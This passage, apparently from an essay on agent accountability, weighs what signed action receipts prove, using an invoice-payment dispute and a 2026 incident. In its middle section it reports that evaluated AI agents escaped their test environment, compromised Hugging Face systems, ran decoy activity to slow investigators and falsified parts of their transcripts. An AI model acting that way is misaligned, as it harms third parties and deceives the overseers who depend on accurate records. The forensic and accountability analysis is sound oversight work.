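Kamimura, by contrast, warns that attestation and behaviour records together can create a false sense of security, partly because even trustworthy software can have bugs in its logging code. Toraman argues that a record that overstates what it proves is worse than no record, because readers can't tell which of its claims are supported. That is too strong for the invoice payment, because a careful investigator can still use the amount, the time and the policy hash even if the description is exaggerated. The danger is to people who rely on the description without checking those fields.

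Both sides would probably agree on what the signatures establish, but they use "behaviour" differently. OPAQUE and Dembowski use it to mean the calls and decisions that a system records. The supplier who lost the money would also include the effects of those calls and whether the agent should have made them.

### Would receipts have helped with the Hugging Face intrusion?

OPAQUE argues that documented policies and sandbox settings don't by themselves prove which controls stayed in force or what a system did. It cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation got out of their intended environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

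This is true, and an attested record could have documented the evaluation environment's settings. But OPAQUE also notes that OpenAI had deliberately reduced some safeguards for the test, so a signed record of those settings would have confirmed what OpenAI already knew.

Receipts would have covered only the actions that passed through a gateway set up to sign them. The most serious actions were outside the intended boundary, where there was no gateway to issue one. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which proposes an identity system for agents in China, acknowledges this limit. The system's signatures can attribute signed interactions, but harm outside the protocol has to be traced with conventional evidence.

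Hugging Face used that kind of evidence when it was attacked. According to Forrester, its staff analysed more than 17,000 events within hours, with the help of a language model they ran themselves. The records were Hugging Face's own, so it didn't need the attacker's cooperation.

Kroehl makes the best case for receipts here. If each important action had produced a signed record at the time, investigators would not have had to reconstruct the sequence of events from the logs of a system the intrusion had put in doubt. Kroehl concedes that such records would not have prevented the intrusion.

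Even so, investigators would still have had much of their work to do with signed records. Kroehl writes that the intruding agent carried out decoy activity to slow them down. A decoy is a real action, so its receipt would have been as valid as any other, and the investigators would still have had to work out which actions mattered.

The stronger argument for receipts is that the records investigators examined at OpenAI had gaps and small falsifications. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days there. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that they had about 1,300 transcripts and a collection of more than 70,000 messages and files, but that a small fraction of the relevant activity was missing from this material. The agents had also falsified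 parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated, though always on a small scale.

A second record, written where the agents couldn't reach it, could have exposed such falsifications. Numbered receipts could also have shown the investigators whether they had everything the gateway recorded. OpenAI gave them a more comprehensive set of transcripts only after they noted that the earlier material was incomplete. Neither measure would have recovered an action that no recorder captured.

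The investigators could also read the agents' raw reasoning, which outsiders rarely see. Even so, METR writes only that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" an interest in how the evaluation's automatic scoring worked. Signed transcripts would have made the text's authenticity more certain, but the conclusion about motive would still have been an interpretation.

### What receipts contribute to judging conduct

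Valid receipts are still very useful to people who have to judge the invoice payment, most immediately because they settle some facts. The company can't later claim that the order was for 420 euros or that a different policy was in force, and the vendor can't claim that somebody had altered the agent.

Receipts also let an investigator compare an agent's conduct over time. Suppose they show that the agent held 70% of payments to new accounts for approval in January but only 40% in March. If the policy hash changed on 1 February, the investigator knows to check that change first. If none of the measurements changed, the cause lies in something they don't cover. Either way, the drop counts as drift only if the invoices from both months are comparable.

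Finally, receipts help to attribute actions. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* describes a scheme in which a signature links an action to an agent, and separate credentials link the agent to the person or organisation behind it. This also protects a company from being blamed for actions its agent's key never signed, although a thief who has the key could sign actions in the company's name.

Attribution identifies who has to answer for an action, but it doesn't establish who is to blame. In the invoice case, the vendor suspected the company's staff of loosening the settings, and the matching measurements rule this out. They leave open whether the vendor should have sold an agent that acts on small print, and whether the company should have let it pay new accounts without anyone's approval.
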